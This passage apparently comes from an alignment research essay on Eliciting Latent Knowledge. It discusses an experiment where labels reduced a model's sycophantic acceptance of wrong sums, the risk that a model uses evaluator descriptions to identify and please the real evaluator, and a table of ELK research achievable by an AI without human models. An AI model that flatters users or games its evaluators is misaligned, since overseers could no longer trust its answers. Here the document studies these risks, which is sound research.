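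With correct labels, the model wrongly accepted a sum in 21.6% of its answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with random ones. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4%. The average for correct labels combines very different runs, since the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine and stayed sycophantic in the other three. The error figures appear to be shares of all answers, about half of which concerned wrong sums. If so, the model still accepted roughly four in ten wrong sums when given correct labels.

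The reward makes this weaker evidence about ELK. When s is below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earns more than accepting it. Because s was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, about half the training examples rewarded the truth. The model could have learned to tell the truth at levels below about 67% and agree with the user above that, then followed the same rule at 0%. In ELK, the trainers can't reward the truth in the cases that matter, because they don't know what it is.

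ARC had considered a similar idea among the 2022 contest proposals. Trainers would label data by how much care each evaluator took, from level 1 to level N, then ask the model for the answer at a much higher level. ARC expected the model to learn which evaluators produced the data at each level. It might then behave badly at a level that no real evaluator could have reached, or treat that level as a recording error.

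*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses the same risk, that a model may use a description to identify the real evaluator instead of taking the description at face value. The paper argues that models will take descriptions at face value to some extent, since they are useful evidence about the evaluator, but treats this as uncertain. It also argues that accurately describing how people gave feedback is easier than giving accurate feedback. This seems right for a known fault, such as people preferring answers that agree with them. But the owner who is fooled by the screen can't describe the mistake so specifically, and would have to ask for the judgement of "someone whom no tampering can fool". To answer as that person would, the model has to report what it has worked out about the diamond, so the description helps only if the model already connects those words with its own knowledge.

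### Research that could proceed without human models

One objection to STEM AI is that it couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not thinking about them. ELK is a partial exception, because some ELK research needs no information about people. The table sorts this research by what it requires.

| Research | What an AI without human models could do | What people would have to add |
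|---|---|---|
| Theorems about honesty and translation | State and prove them | A judgement of whether the assumptions fit real questions |
| Penalties on a reporter's length or running time | Test them in toy worlds with programmed observers | An estimate of how complex human judgement is |
| Explanations of trained networks | Explain networks trained on physics or games | Trusted cases, sensors and a choice of which differences matter |
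| Probes of language models | Improve the mathematics of the search | Statements with known answers, in human language |
| Mind-blindness and descriptions of evaluators | Very little | A model of people, or a network that has learned one |
| Separating claims from facts | Estimate probabilities once the statements are in place | Rules for interpreting documents and their sources |

The theorems are the clearest case, because neither the proofs of Friedl and colleagues nor the theorem on natural latents requires anyone to be human. An AI trained only on mathematics could look for stronger versions of either, such as one that bounds the length of the translation map.

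Toy worlds allow more experiments. In ARC's Game of Life example, a short program already stands in for the person. Researchers could give an AI thousands of such programs, with different objects and typical mistakes, and ask it for a training method that selects the translator every time. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest replacing the person in debate and iterated amplification too, where some technical results might carry over if an algorithm independent of people supplied the feedback.

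Such results might not apply to real people, whose concepts are vaguer and whose mistakes are less regular. Researchers could make the programmed observers more lifelike, but the AI would then learn about people from them. Work on explaining networks, such as ARC's heuristic explanations, has a similar limit. The weights of a network trained on videos of people probably contain a model of people, so an AI that studied those weights would be studying a human model. To avoid this, researchers would have to give it networks trained on physics, games or artificial environments.

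If an AI without human models found a method, someone would still have to apply it to a question in human words, for instance by choosing the sensors.
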